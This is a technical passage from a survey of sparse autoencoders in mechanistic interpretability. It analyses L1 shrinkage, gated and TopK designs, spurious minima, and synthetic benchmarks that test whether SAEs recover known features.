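Shrinkage subtracts a fixed amount from each feature's strength, so weak features lose the largest fraction. At λ = 0.5, a feature of strength 1 loses a quarter of its size, one of strength 0.3 loses five sixths, and one of strength 0.2 vanishes. A feature that is always this weak gets no atom. Wright and Sharkey (2024), in *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs*, derived this result and then measured shrinkage in SAEs trained on Pythia-70m, a small language model. In five of its six layers, the reconstructions averaged only 84% to 89% of the length of the original activations.

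The one-feature calculation wrongly predicts that the amount of shrinkage does not depend on how often a feature occurs. When Wright and Sharkey refitted the decoder without the penalty, frequent features grew by a larger factor than rare ones, with a correlation of 0.79 between the factor and the logarithm of frequency. The calculation therefore explains only part of the shrinkage in a real model, where features also interfere with one another.

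Interference can shrink codes even without a penalty. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three features in two dimensions, where the second and third point in opposite directions. True strengths of 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8 produce the point (0.5, 0.2), because the third feature cancels most of the second. An SAE that minimizes the paper's penalty-free loss returns 0.5, 0.2 and 0. This failure belongs under the first of the five questions, the assumptions about the data, because we can no longer tell from the point that the third feature was active.

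### Refitting only the sizes

To separate shrinkage from other errors, one can freeze a trained SAE's atoms and its choice of active latents for each input, then re-optimise only the sizes of the codes. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, ran this test on a toy network that compresses 32 features into 8 dimensions. The network represented 22 of the features and dropped the other 10. Bal compared an L1 SAE and a TopK SAE, each with 128 latents and about 4 active per input, on 5,000 held-out activations.

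| | L1 | TopK |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in squared error after refitting | 91.2% | 64.8% |
| Average change in code size | +22.5% | −0.05% |

The L1 codes were much too small. The TopK codes were also inaccurate, or refitting would not have helped, but their errors went in both directions and cancelled on average.

The test does not change the atoms, so it cannot show whether they are right. Bal checked that separately, counting a feature as recovered if some atom had a cosine similarity of at least 0.90 with it. The TopK SAE recovered all 22 features with each of three seeds, and the L1 SAE recovered 77% on average. 128 random directions in 8 dimensions would recover about 11% of features, so both results are far above chance.

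Before refitting, the average squared errors were 0.0143 for L1 and 0.0106 for TopK. If the percentages in the table apply to these averages, refitting would reduce them to about 0.0013 and 0.0037. The L1 model would then reconstruct the data better than the TopK model, even though it recovered fewer features.

A weaker penalty did not help either. At λ = 0.003 instead of 0.1, the L1 SAE used about 15 latents per input and recovered only 15% of the features.

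Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, ran a related test on a one-layer language model. They froze the directions of an L1 SAE and learned only a new scale and offset for each latent. This removed the shrinkage but closed only a small part of the performance gap between the L1 SAE and their own design (described at the end of this section). They infer that their design also learns better directions. Without a known true dictionary, "better" can only mean better for sparse reconstruction.

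### When the wrong directions cost less

A small example shows how an L1 penalty can favour the wrong atoms. Let a and b be two unit-length atoms at right angles. Each data point contains both with probability q, and otherwise just one of them, chosen at random. Their strengths vary uniformly between 0.9 and 1.1. The learned codes can be negative, but they must reconstruct the data exactly, so dictionaries differ in score only through the L1 penalty on their codes.

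A rival dictionary keeps a but replaces b with the blend c = (a + b)/√2. Since b = √2c − a, a point with strengths s and t becomes

sa + tb = (s − t)a + √2tc.

When both atoms are active, s and t nearly cancel in the first term. Their average difference is 0.2/3 = 0.067, so the average penalty is 0.067 + 1.414 = 1.481, compared with 2 for the true dictionary. The penalty is lower because the diagonal of a unit square, 1.414, is shorter than two of its sides, which total 2. The table also includes a second rival, made of the two diagonals (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2.

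| Data point | Probability | Cost with a and b | Cost with a and c | Cost with the two diagonals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| only a | (1 − q)/2 | 1 | 1 | 1.414 |
| only b | (1 − q)/2 | 1 | 2.414 | 1.414 |
| both | q | 2 | 1.481 | 1.461 |
| average L1 cost | | 1 + q | 1.707 − 0.226q | 1.414 + 0.047q |
| average number of nonzero codes | | 1 + q | 1.5 + 0.5q | 2 |

The dictionary with the blend has a lower L1 penalty than the true one once q exceeds 0.707/1.226, or about 0.58. The diagonals have a lower penalty than the true dictionary once q exceeds about 0.43. At q = 0.8, the penalty is 1.8 for the true dictionary, 1.53 for the one with the blend and 1.45 for the diagonals.

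Counting nonzero codes gives the opposite ranking for every q below 1. Apart from harmless changes, the true dictionary is the only one that needs as few as 1 + q nonzero codes per point on average. A dictionary without a needs two codes for each point that contains only a, and likewise for b. No single atom fits all the points that contain both, because the ratio of s to t varies. The problem therefore has a unique sparsest solution, but replacing the count with the L1 norm gives a different solution the best score.

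Most SAEs use ReLU and cannot produce the negative codes that this example needs, but they usually have spare latents, which can also lower the penalty. Suppose the model keeps a and b and adds c as a third latent. A point with both features active can then use c for the part they share, plus a little of a or b, whichever is stronger. The average penalty for these points falls from 2 to about 1.43, with no negative codes and no more active latents than before. The extra latent lowers the penalty for every q above 0, although a one-layer encoder can compute these codes only approximately.

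Till (2024), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Find "True Features"?*, argued that L1 can lead latents to represent common combinations of features instead of the features themselves. *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* reports such combined latents in follow-up experiments. *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs* describes a related failure, in which the latent for a main feature does not activate on some inputs that contain it, because another feature is present. In its toy models, this happened even when the two features did not always occur together, depending on the strength of the sparsity penalty.

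### When the true dictionary is a local minimum

Even if the true dictionary does not have the lowest L1 penalty, a run that starts near it might stay there. *Unique Sharp Local Minimum in ℓ1-minimization Complete Dictionary Learning* (Wang, Wu and Yu, 2019) works out when this is possible for complete dictionaries, noiseless data and exact reconstruction. It extends a nearly exact condition from *Local Identifiability of l1-minimization Dictionary Learning* (Wu, 2015).

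The two-atom example shows what the condition measures. Tilt b by a small angle ε towards a. On points that contain both atoms, the tilted atom now supplies a little of a, so the code for a falls by about ε. On points that contain only b, the model has to subtract that unwanted piece of a, which costs about ε. Points that contain only a do not change. The average change in cost is

ε · ((1 − q)/2 − q),

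which is positive only if q is below 1/3. Above 1/3, the true dictionary is not even a local minimum, and descent that started exactly there could move away. This happens well before either rival in the table becomes cheaper.

In the general condition, two things push atoms away from their true directions: codes that tend to be active together with matching signs, and atoms that are not at right angles. The data points on which an atom is inactive push back. For K atoms that all have the same positive similarity μ to one another, and codes with exactly s nonzero Gaussian weights, the true dictionary is a sharp local minimum if and only if

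μ√s < (K − s)/(K − 1).

With 20 atoms, μ must be below about 0.17 if 10 are active at a time, or below about 0.35 if 5 are. A minimum is sharp if the loss rises at least in proportion to the distance from it, as |x| does at zero but x² does not.

The true dictionary can be a local minimum and still not have the lowest penalty. Suppose each strength in the two-atom example is positive or negative at random. On points that contain both atoms, equal increases now cancel the reductions in penalty from a tilt, so the true dictionary is a local minimum for every q below 1. The dictionary with the blend now has a penalty of 1.707 + 0.740q, which is never the lowest. But the diagonals have the same penalty as before, which is still lower than the true dictionary's when q is above 0.43.

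Wang and colleagues give a similar counterexample. Their two atoms are also at right angles, and each is active with probability 0.67. When both are active, their weights have nearly equal size and either equal or opposite signs. The expected cost is 10.74 for the true dictionary and 10.59 for the diagonals.

Wang and colleagues also prove that the true dictionary is the only possible sharp local minimum. A common practice is to train from several starting points and keep the dictionary with the lowest loss. In the counterexample, this would discard a run that had found the true dictionary, while testing for sharpness would keep it. Their sharpness test perturbs the problem slightly and checks whether the minimum moves, but they warn that it works only when there is very little noise. The theorem does not cover an SAE that leaves part of the data unexplained.

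### An L1 model that moves away from the truth

Song and colleagues compared L1 and TopK SAEs on a known dictionary of 16 random atoms in 8 dimensions. Each of the 50,000 data points combined 3 atoms with Gaussian weights. Both SAEs had 16 latents, and the TopK model used the correct k = 3. Across five seeds, the TopK model's MCC with the true dictionary rose to 0.97, while the L1 model's peaked at 0.72, then fell to 0.63.

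The final score is even worse than it looks, because two random dictionaries of this size would score roughly 0.6. In so few dimensions, the best match between unrelated atoms is fairly close. By the end of training, the L1 model had lost most of the little it had recovered.

The fall makes short training an unlikely explanation, since further training made the result worse. It also suggests that the loss kept improving as the dictionary moved away from the truth, as expected if the true dictionary does not minimise the loss. But the experiment does not prove this, because Song and colleagues do not report the loss at the true dictionary, which the comparison from the first section requires. The runs could have drifted towards a poor local minimum while a better one existed closer to the truth.

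The ReLU also put the L1 model at a disadvantage, separately from the penalty. The true weights are negative half the time, and a ReLU latent can represent only one sign of its atom, so covering both signs of 16 atoms would take 32 latents. The TopK encoder in Song and colleagues' proof selects latents by absolute value and returns signed codes. If the trained TopK model did the same, part of the gap between 0.97 and 0.63 comes from how the two models handle signs. A fair test would use positive weights or let both models use negative codes, and it would need a larger dictionary, such as the one with 3,200 features in the next section.

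In this experiment, the MCC between L1 runs followed the MCC with the truth and ended at a similar value. But runs can agree with each other without matching the truth (see the first section). This matters for a later section, where L1 models trained on a language model agree more across seeds than TopK models do.

### Gated encoders

An ordinary encoder uses one number per latent to determine both whether the latent is active and how strongly. Only whether it is active needs a sparsity penalty, so Rajamanoharan and colleagues split the encoder into two paths. The gate path computes a number g for each latent and switches the latent on if g is positive. The magnitude path computes the size of the code with its own scale and offset. The final code is the magnitude if the gate is on and zero otherwise.

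Gradient descent cannot train the gate through this on-off switch, which has no useful slope. Instead, the loss has three terms:

‖y − ŷ‖² + λ · Σ ReLU(g) + ‖y − ŷ′‖².

The first term is the usual reconstruction error. The second applies the L1 penalty to the gate alone. The third is the error of a second reconstruction, ŷ′, made by passing the gate's positive values through a frozen copy of the decoder. Freezing the copy prevents this penalised reconstruction from changing the atoms directly. When Rajamanoharan and colleagues let it change them, performance fell.

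In the earlier example with x = 1 and λ = 0.5, the L1 penalty still shrinks the gate to 0.75. That is positive, so the latent is on, and the magnitude path can output the correct value of 1. Across several language models, gated SAEs needed about half as many active latents as L1 SAEs for comparable reconstruction. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found essentially no shrinkage where they measured it.

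The design does not remove every effect of the penalty. In the one-feature case, the gate still goes to zero when the feature is weaker than λ/2, and the feature is lost. The penalty on the gate is also still lower when one latent represents a common combination of features, so the choice of active latents can remain biased even when their sizes are correct. These experiments used real language models, so they could not measure how many true features either design recovered.

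### What TopK assumes by fixing k

TopK has no penalty, so shrinking the k codes it keeps would only increase the reconstruction error. However, the researcher has to choose k, and every input gets the same number of active latents.

In the two-atom example, some points contain one atom and others contain two. With k = 1, no dictionary can reconstruct the points that contain both. With k = 2, any two different directions in the plane reconstruct every point perfectly, so the true dictionary has the same loss as any other such pair.

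BatchTopK relaxes the rule by fixing only the average number of active latents across a batch. If that average is exactly 1 + q and signed codes are allowed, only the true dictionary reconstructs the data perfectly. But at q = 0.8, the true dictionary needs 1.8 active latents on average and the dictionary with the blend needs 1.9, so setting the average about 6% too high would let both reconstruct the data perfectly.

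The first section described Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's test of a limit that is too low. They found that a limit that is too high also leads BatchTopK SAEs to solutions that mix features. They conclude that the limit in most commonly used SAEs is too low.

Song and colleagues varied k in a separate test with 40 atoms in 8 dimensions and 8 atoms active in each data point. Recovery was best at the true value, k = 8, and fell faster below it than above. They recommend setting k to about 1.2 to 1.5 times the estimated sparsity. This test is weak support for that advice, because any 8 linearly independent atoms span all 8 dimensions. At k = 8, almost any dictionary can therefore reconstruct the data perfectly, and the uniqueness theorem does not apply.

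Bal's toy network gives somewhat better support for setting k above the average number of active features. On average, only about 1.1 of its 22 represented features were active at once, and the TopK SAE recovered all of them at k = 4. But it recovered 53% at k = 6, and at k = 13 it recovered 11%, no better than random directions.

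## Sparse autoencoders tested on a known dictionary

The synthetic comparisons in the previous section used at most 40 features, while SAEs for language models often have tens of thousands of latents. Several SAE designs fail differently in larger synthetic tests. Even with the correct number of latents and sparsity, they explain about two thirds of the variance in the data but learn almost none of the features that generated it.

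### 3,200 features in 100 dimensions

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) uses 3,200 random unit-length directions in 100 dimensions as the true features. Each data point is a sum of its active features, with positive weights that are mostly close to 1. In the first version, each feature is active with probability 0.00625, independently of the others, so a data point has 20 active features on average. In the second version, the probabilities range from about 3 in a million to 6 in a hundred, and the average number of active features is still about 20.

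All the SAEs had 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active latents per input, which matches the ground truth. The positive weights avoid the sign problem that complicated the earlier comparison of L1 and TopK.

The test covered TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs. JumpReLU sets a latent to zero unless it exceeds a learned threshold. A Matryoshka SAE adds up the losses of several reconstructions. The first uses only a small initial group of latents and each later one uses more, so the early latents have to reconstruct the data without the rest.

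When all features occurred equally often, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, in line with the MCC of 0.97 that Song and colleagues found for TopK on a much smaller dictionary. BatchTopK found only 3 of the 3,200, counting a feature as found if its nearest learned atom had a cosine similarity above 0.8. JumpReLU and Matryoshka also recovered almost none. These three designs still had an explained variance of about 0.67.

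With unequal frequencies, TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered between 7% and 9%. Nearly all of the recovered features were among the most frequent.

### Uniqueness is not the obstacle

The spark condition requires every set of 2k atoms to be linearly independent. Any 100 random directions in 100 dimensions are linearly independent with probability 1, so the condition holds up to k = 50. The number of active features averages 20, with a standard deviation of about 4.5, and fewer than one data point in 100 million has more than 50. Because the features are active independently, every combination also occurs with enough data.

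With unlimited data, a dictionary that reconstructs every point exactly from codes this sparse must therefore be the true one, up to order, sign and scale. But an explained variance of 0.67 is far from exact reconstruction, and the theorem does not restrict dictionaries that fit this loosely.

TopK could not have fitted the data exactly either, because it allows only 20 latents for each point and about 44% of the points contain more than 20 features. It still recovered the dictionary and BatchTopK did not, although BatchTopK suits these data better in theory because it can use more latents on some points and fewer on others.

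### How much random directions explain

An explained variance of 0.67 is less impressive than it sounds. Take one data point and 3,200 directions chosen at random, with no training at all, and pick the 20 directions closest to the point's own. Each has a cosine similarity of about 0.28 with the point. When we add them up, the parts that lie along the point accumulate to 20 × 0.28 = 5.6. The sideways parts are unrelated to one another and mostly cancel, leaving a length of about √(20 × 0.92) = 4.3. After rescaling, the sum explains

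5.6² / (5.6² + 4.3²) ≈ 0.63

of the point's squared length. A linear encoder can make this selection, because it only has to compare the point with each direction. BatchTopK's trained dictionary therefore explained only about 4 percentage points more than an untrained one could.

The same calculation works for a language model. For 73,728 random directions in 2,304 dimensions, with 160 active latents, it predicts an explained variance of 0.41. Korznikov and colleagues measured 0.43 when they trained a BatchTopK SAE of this size on activations from Gemma-2-2B, a small language model, with the SAE's decoder frozen at random directions.

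With a simple encoder, the true dictionary does not explain much more of the variance. In the 3,200-feature test, the other active features add noise to each latent's input, with a standard deviation nearly half the strength of a typical feature. Some of the roughly 3,180 inactive features will therefore score highly by chance. If each latent measures only how well the data point matches its true feature, only about 7 of the 20 selected latents belong to features that are present, and a rough estimate of the explained variance is 0.7.

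Learning the true features instead of random directions therefore lowers the loss only slightly. Random directions explain about 63% of the variance, the true features explain about 70% with this encoder, and the failing SAEs ended up between the two.

### Did the failing runs miss a better solution?

For BatchTopK with equal frequencies, the estimate suggests that they did. The true dictionary's figure of 0.7 could only rise with a better-trained encoder, and BatchTopK reached 0.67. This would put the failure under the third of the five questions (whether descent reaches a global minimiser), or under the fifth if the run was still slowly improving. But the margin is small and the estimate is rough. A direct test would start a BatchTopK SAE from the solution TopK found and see whether training moves away from it.

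Matryoshka has a different problem. Its loss does not favour the true dictionary when all features are equally common. If the first reconstruction used 100 latents and each matched a different true feature, they would cover only 3% of all feature activity. Directions that blend many features would reconstruct the data better, so this failure belongs at least partly under the second question, about the loss.

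When features occur with unequal frequencies, reconstruction error is nearly the same whether recovery is good or bad. All four designs had an explained variance of 0.71, although TopK found about five times as many features as the others. This is more surprising if the recovered features are the most common ones, because TopK's 43% would then account for about 99% of all feature activity, and the other designs' 7% to 9% for only 50% to 59%. The other designs reached the same explained variance by using atoms that do not match any single feature.

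Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its strict limit on every input, which leaves less room for alternative solutions. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it separately, and BatchTopK did just as well as TopK in a different synthetic test.

### A latent that responds to two features

That test comes from Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, who also describe several ways in which training can fail. Their theory simplifies the loss by treating features as so rare that each data point contains only one. The simplified loss is

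Σ M_d ‖w_d − W_D σ(W_E w_d)‖²,

where w_d is the direction of feature d, W_E and W_D are the encoder and decoder weights, and σ is the activation function. The weight M_d grows with how often feature d appears alone and with its average squared strength.

Their main example has two features, (1, 0) and (0, 1), with equal weights M₁ = M₂ = 1. The SAE has two latents and lets only the more active one through, if its activation is positive. Latent 1 has encoder weights (1, 1) and decoder direction (½, ½). Latent 2 has all its weights set to zero.

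| Input | Output of latent 1 | Reconstruction | Error | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | (½, ½) | (½, −½) | ½ |
| (0, 1) | 1 | (½, ½) | (−½, ½) | ½ |

The total loss is 1. The correct solution, with one latent for each feature, has a loss of 0.

Gradient descent does not move from this point. The first feature pulls the decoder direction towards (1, 0), the second pulls it towards (0, 1), and the two pulls cancel. Changing the encoder weights of latent 1 only changes a reconstruction's length along (½, ½). Both errors are at right angles to that direction, so a small change in length does not reduce them. Latent 2 is dead, so it gets no gradient.

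### Partial minima and local minima

Tang and colleagues call this point a partial minimum. Changing only the decoder can't lower the loss there, and neither can changing only the encoder without altering the pattern of active latents. A local minimum is a stricter condition because small changes to both at once can't lower the loss either.

The function (1 − uv)² shows the difference. At u = v = 0, its value is 1. Changing only u or only v leaves the product at zero, so the value stays at 1, but setting both to 0.1 lowers it to about 0.98. The point u = v = 0 is therefore a partial minimum but also a saddle point, which gradient descent can usually leave.

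In the two-feature example, the activation rule decides whether a small joint change can lower the loss. Suppose first that the SAE has no limit on the number of active latents and uses only ReLU. Give latent 2 the encoder weights (ε, 0) and the decoder direction (ε, −ε). It now responds slightly to the first feature and corrects part of its error, and the loss becomes

1 − 2ε² + 2ε⁴.

For ε = 0.1 this is 0.9802. The point is a saddle, and a run that starts with small random weights in latent 2 could move away from it.

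With the original rule, which keeps only one latent, this change has no effect because latent 1 still has a much larger activation for both features and latent 2 stays off. Both reconstructions therefore lie on the line through the origin along latent 1's decoder direction. If this line is at an angle t to the first feature, the smallest possible squared errors are sin² t and cos² t, which add up to 1 for every t. No small change to the weights can bring the loss below 1, so this is a spurious local minimum.

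It is also part of a flat valley, because every such line gives the same loss. Latent 1 could rotate towards the first feature without changing the loss until it no longer responded to the second, and latent 2 could then learn to represent the second. The average gradient does not move the run along this valley, but random differences between batches might.

The example depends on the two features having equal weight. If the first counts twice as much, the blend is no longer a partial minimum. Suppose we alternate between finding the best decoder for the current encoder and the best encoder for the current decoder. Each round doubles the ratio of latent 1's encoder weight on the first feature to its weight on the second, so the latent drifts towards the first feature until almost nothing of the second is left.

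This also raises a doubt about the general theorem. Tang and colleagues state that there is a partial minimum with positive loss for every way of dividing the features among the latents that meets two conditions. At least one latent must respond to several features, and some encoder must be able to produce the division. Two features at right angles with unequal weights appear to be a counterexample when one latent responds to both. Even where the theorem holds, it does not show that gradient descent gets stuck, because some partial minima are saddle points.

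The simplified loss is also a poor guide to the 3,200-feature test. It differs from the true loss by at most n²C(1 − S)², where n is the number of features, S is the smallest probability that a feature is inactive, and C is the largest squared error on any data point. In that test, n(1 − S) = 20, so the bound is 400C, which is too large to be useful. Spurious minima like those in the two-feature example may have trapped BatchTopK, but the theory does not establish that they did.

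Dead latents may keep real SAEs from reaching a lower loss. Tang and colleagues trained SAEs with 131,072 latents on Llama 3.1 8B for 30,000 steps. Resetting dead latents after 5,000 steps gave a lower final loss than ordinary training. So the ordinary run had not reached the best available solution, but this comparison alone doesn't show whether it was stuck in a local minimum or just training slowly.

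### Zero loss without any true feature

Even a loss of zero does not guarantee recovery. The simplified loss is zero whenever the SAE correctly reconstructs each feature by itself. Tang and colleagues point out that many sets of weights can do this if there are more latents than features. In one of their examples with four true features, the loss is close to zero but none of the learned directions matches a feature.

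A smaller example shows how this works. Take the same two features and a ReLU SAE with three latents, which point along

d₁ = (1, 1)/√2, d₂ = (1, −1)/√2 and d₃ = (−1, 1)/√2.

If each latent uses the same weights in the encoder and the decoder, the input (1, 0) activates d₁ and d₂, each with strength 0.707, and their weighted sum is (1, 0). The input (0, 1) activates d₁ and d₃ with the same strength, and their weighted sum is (0, 1). The loss is zero even though every latent is 45 degrees away from the nearest true feature.

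This does not contradict the uniqueness theorem, because the solution uses two active latents for a data point that contains one feature. If the SAE could use only one latent per data point, each feature would have to lie along a single atom, and the learned dictionary would contain both true features. The problem here comes from a loss that does not penalise extra active latents, although Tang and colleagues describe it as a lack of identifiability. An L1 penalty would be higher for the two-latent solution than for the true one, at 1.414 per input instead of 1.

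The true features may not give a low loss either. Tang and colleagues prove that if the encoder and decoder both use the true features, the simplified loss is at most n²M² times the sum of the weights M_d, where M is the largest overlap between two features. An SAE that always outputs zero has a loss equal to that sum, so the bound is useful only if M is below 1/n, or about 0.0003 for 3,200 features. But by the Welch bound, at least two of 3,200 features in 100 dimensions must have an overlap of about 0.1 or more, so the theorem cannot show that the true dictionary is close to optimal in that test.

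### Recovery when features interfere less

Tang and colleagues compared several SAE designs on their own synthetic data, which had 1,000 features in 768 dimensions, each active about 1% of the time. The SAEs had 16,000 latents. They counted a feature as recovered if its similarity to some latent's encoder weights was above 0.95.

| Design | 3,200 features, equal frequencies | 3,200 features, unequal frequencies | 1,000 features |
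|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% | 84.9% |
| BatchTopK | 0.1% | 7–9% | 84.8% |
| Matryoshka | almost none | 7–9% | 83.7% |
| JumpReLU | almost none | 7–9% | 0% |

BatchTopK and Matryoshka nearly matched TopK on the 1,000-feature data, so their failure in the first test is not inherent to their designs. One likely reason for the difference is interference. If k random features of strength 1 are active in n dimensions, they change the input of an unrelated latent by about √(k/n). This is 0.45 for the first test, with 20 features in 100 dimensions, and 0.11 for the second, with 10 features in 768. The real figure for the second test is lower because Tang and colleagues adjusted the directions to reduce their overlap. They also gave the SAEs many spare latents, so interference may not be the only cause.

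JumpReLU failed on both datasets. An L1 SAE with ReLU also recovered 0% of the 1,000 features. These two scores may understate what the SAEs learned, since the test measures encoder weights, and a good encoder's weights need not point in the same directions as the decoder's. Tang and colleagues also tested training with some features fixed in advance, which a later section covers.

### A benchmark with correlation and hierarchy

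Both tests used features that were active independently, which is unrealistic for language. A text that mentions a golden retriever also mentions a dog, and some topics regularly appear together. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) introduces a larger benchmark with both kinds of dependence. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, and on average 34 are active in each data point. A few features are very common and many are rare.

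Two thirds of the features (10,880) belong to 128 trees. Each feature above the lowest level of a tree has four children, which are more specific features. A child can be active only when its parent is active, and no two children of the same parent can be active at once. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also added weaker random correlations between features.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend SAEs with only 4,096 latents because a real language model probably has more features than any SAE has latents. A dictionary of 4,096 atoms cannot contain all 16,384 features, so blending several features into one latent lowers the squared error. They acknowledge this and treat it as part of the problem that a better design should solve, but they also conclude that the limitation lies in SAE designs and their training, since the features really are linear directions. The uniqueness theorem doesn't apply to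 these narrow SAEs and blending lowers their loss, so imperfect recovery is weak evidence that gradient descent went wrong.

They trained five designs on 200 million data points each, with average sparsity from 15 to 45 active latents and five seeds per setting. Matryoshka SAEs had the best MCC with the true features, even though they reconstructed the data poorly. BatchTopK and JumpReLU fell in the middle, with similar results. Matching pursuit, described below, reconstructed the data best but recovered the features poorly. Standard L1 SAEs were generally weak, but had the best MCC when each feature's strength varied greatly between data points.

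They also treated each latent as a detector for its best-matching feature and calculated its F1 score, which is high only if the latent rarely fires by mistake and rarely misses the feature. The best Matryoshka SAEs scored about 0.88, while linear classifiers trained with the correct labels averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features. Each classifier is a weighted sum followed by a threshold, much like the encoder of a single latent, so one-layer encoders could detect these features better than the trained SAEs did.

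At low sparsity targets, many Matryoshka latents almost never fired. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that the SAEs had settled into poor local minima. Changing an auxiliary loss that gives inactive latents a training signal reduced the number of rarely firing latents and improved recovery.

### Better reconstruction with the wrong features

Matching pursuit replaces the one-layer encoder with a search. It finds the atom that best matches the data point, subtracts that atom's contribution, and repeats this on what is left, for k steps in total. Each choice depends on the earlier ones, so the search should handle overlapping features better.

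Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reduced the number of dimensions from 1,536 to 256 while keeping the number of features the same, which makes the features overlap more. As overlap increased, explained variance rose for matching pursuit, but its MCC and F1 score fell. Explained variance fell for the other designs.

Part of the reason is that any point is easier to fit in fewer dimensions. Among 4,096 random directions in 1,536 dimensions, the best match typically explains a little under 1% of a point's squared length. In 256 dimensions it explains about 5%. Searching for the best match 25 times can therefore remove much of the error with atoms unrelated to the true features.

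Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call this overfitting, but their generator can produce any number of new points, so a larger sample would not solve the problem. The failure occurs because the loss rewards reconstruction with atoms other than the true ones. A more powerful encoder can make this worse, although the limits of one-layer encoders also cause problems, as a later section explains.

### Two studies that rank the designs differently

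Korznikov and colleagues also ran their four designs on SynthSAEBench. They measured recovery by matching each feature to its nearest counterpart and averaging the similarity between true and learned features.

| Design | Explained variance, k = 20 | Average similarity, k = 20 | Explained variance, k = 100 | Average similarity, k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.897 | 0.644 | 0.947 | 0.825 |
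| BatchTopK | 0.799 | 0.322 | 0.891 | 0.489 |
| JumpReLU | 0.844 | 0.441 | 0.889 | 0.499 |
| Matryoshka | 0.773 | 0.309 | 0.840 | 0.375 |

Here TopK was better at both reconstruction and recovery. At k = 20, it left 10% of the variance unexplained, compared with 20% for BatchTopK. TopK's codes also satisfy BatchTopK's limit of an average of 20 active latents per input, since they use exactly 20 for each. This is the clearest evidence that a failing run missed a better solution. However, BatchTopK chooses latents across a whole batch, so with TopK's weights it might choose different ones and reconstruct the data less well.

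All four designs recovered features better at k = 100 than at k = 20, although the data average only 34 active features. For TopK, similarity rose from 0.644 to 0.825. A limit far above the true average therefore does not always harm recovery, although it did in the small tests in the previous section.

Matryoshka came last in this comparison but first in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's. Korznikov and colleagues must have used wider SAEs than that study or averaged over something other than the features, such as the latents. With 4,096 latents for 16,384 features, each latent would be the nearest match for four features on average. The features are nearly perpendicular, and a direction midway between four perpendicular features has a similarity of only 0.5 with each, so the average over all the features could not reach 0.825.

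Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also used their improved auxiliary loss for Matryoshka. They did not test ordinary TopK, so their results neither confirm nor contradict its lead. The ranking of the other designs seems to depend on details of training and scoring.

### From synthetic data to language models

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe their benchmark as a minimum requirement, because an SAE that cannot find features built to be linear directions is unlikely to succeed on a language model, where features may only partly fit that description. Korznikov and colleagues make a similar argument about their simpler test, saying that more realistic data would only make recovery harder.

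An SAE that fails on simple synthetic data will not necessarily fail on a language model, because simple data can be harder in some respects. In the 3,200-feature test, a feature's similarity to its closest neighbour averages about 0.36, ignoring sign. In SynthSAEBench the average is 0.15, a level that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate a model the size of Gemma-2-2B would reach with a billion features. An SAE that fails with 20 active features in 100 dimensions might do better in a language model with thousands of dimensions, as long as the other conditions are favourable.

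Success on synthetic data may not carry over to real models either. Korznikov and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and compared them with versions that had some weights frozen at or near random values. The frozen versions performed nearly as well on standard tests, and the same was true for other SAE designs. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that TopK's advantage is an artefact of the synthetic set-up. But the standard tests do not measure whether an SAE recovers the true features, so TopK may still have an advantage that they did not detect.

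In their strongest comparison, each decoder direction could move during training but had to keep a similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. The results below are for BatchTopK on Gemma-2-2B.

| Measure | Fully trained | Restricted to near the random start |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.852 | 0.785 |
| Automated interpretability score | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Detecting a concept with one latent | 0.721 | 0.659 |
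| Changing one fact without affecting others | 0.720 | 0.728 |

The restricted SAE could have learned a substantial part of many features, although Korznikov and colleagues describe its directions as nearly random and calculate that they have practically no chance of lying close to a given feature. A unit-length direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of 0.6 to any feature at right angles to that starting point. Versions with a completely frozen decoder are a cleaner control, and they did worse, with an explained variance of 0.57 at best and a score of about 0.56 for changing one fact without affecting others.

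Synthetic data can also test the measures themselves. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, trained 35 SAEs on SynthSAEBench and checked whether scores designed for language models agreed with how well the SAEs recovered the true features. One of these scores, spurious correlation removal, starts with a classifier that has learned a misleading association, such as between being a doctor and being male. It measures how far removing selected latents corrects the bias. When the test removed many latents, SAEs that had recovered the true features better tended to score worse. This makes the score hard to trust on language models, where the true features are unknown.

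Other scores cannot be checked on synthetic vectors, because automated interpretability tests need text that a language model can describe, and tests that change a fact need a model that stores facts. A synthetic benchmark also cannot show how many features a language model has, how strongly they are correlated, or whether all of them are linear directions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had to choose these properties for their data, and they warn that real networks may have other properties that nobody has thought to include.

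## Limited data and limited training time

Every training run uses a finite sample and stops after a finite number of steps. Either limit can prevent it from finding a solution that is unique in theory, even if the loss is right and has no spurious minima. The amounts of data needed to make the solution unique, to include every atom at least once, and to let an efficient algorithm succeed can differ by many orders of magnitude.

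### Enough data for a unique solution

Hillar and Sommer give an explicit size for the collection of codes in their theorem. For m atoms with k active at a time, the collection contains

k · C(m, k)²

codes, where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k atoms from m. With 16 atoms and 3 active, C(16, 3) = 560, so the collection has 3 × 560² = 940,800 codes. Yet in the experiment of this size described earlier, the TopK SAE of Song and colleagues reached an MCC of 0.97 with 50,000 random data points.

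The large number comes from a worst-case argument. The collection gives each of the 560 combinations of atoms 1,680 data points. A rival dictionary also has 560 combinations, and the points from one true combination could, in principle, be spread among them. With 1,680 points in 560 groups, at least one group must contain three or more points. Those three points span the three-dimensional subspace of the true combination, so the rival's three atoms must span it too. This argument holds however the points are spread and for every dictionary that meets the spark condition, but it does not show that a smaller sample would fail.

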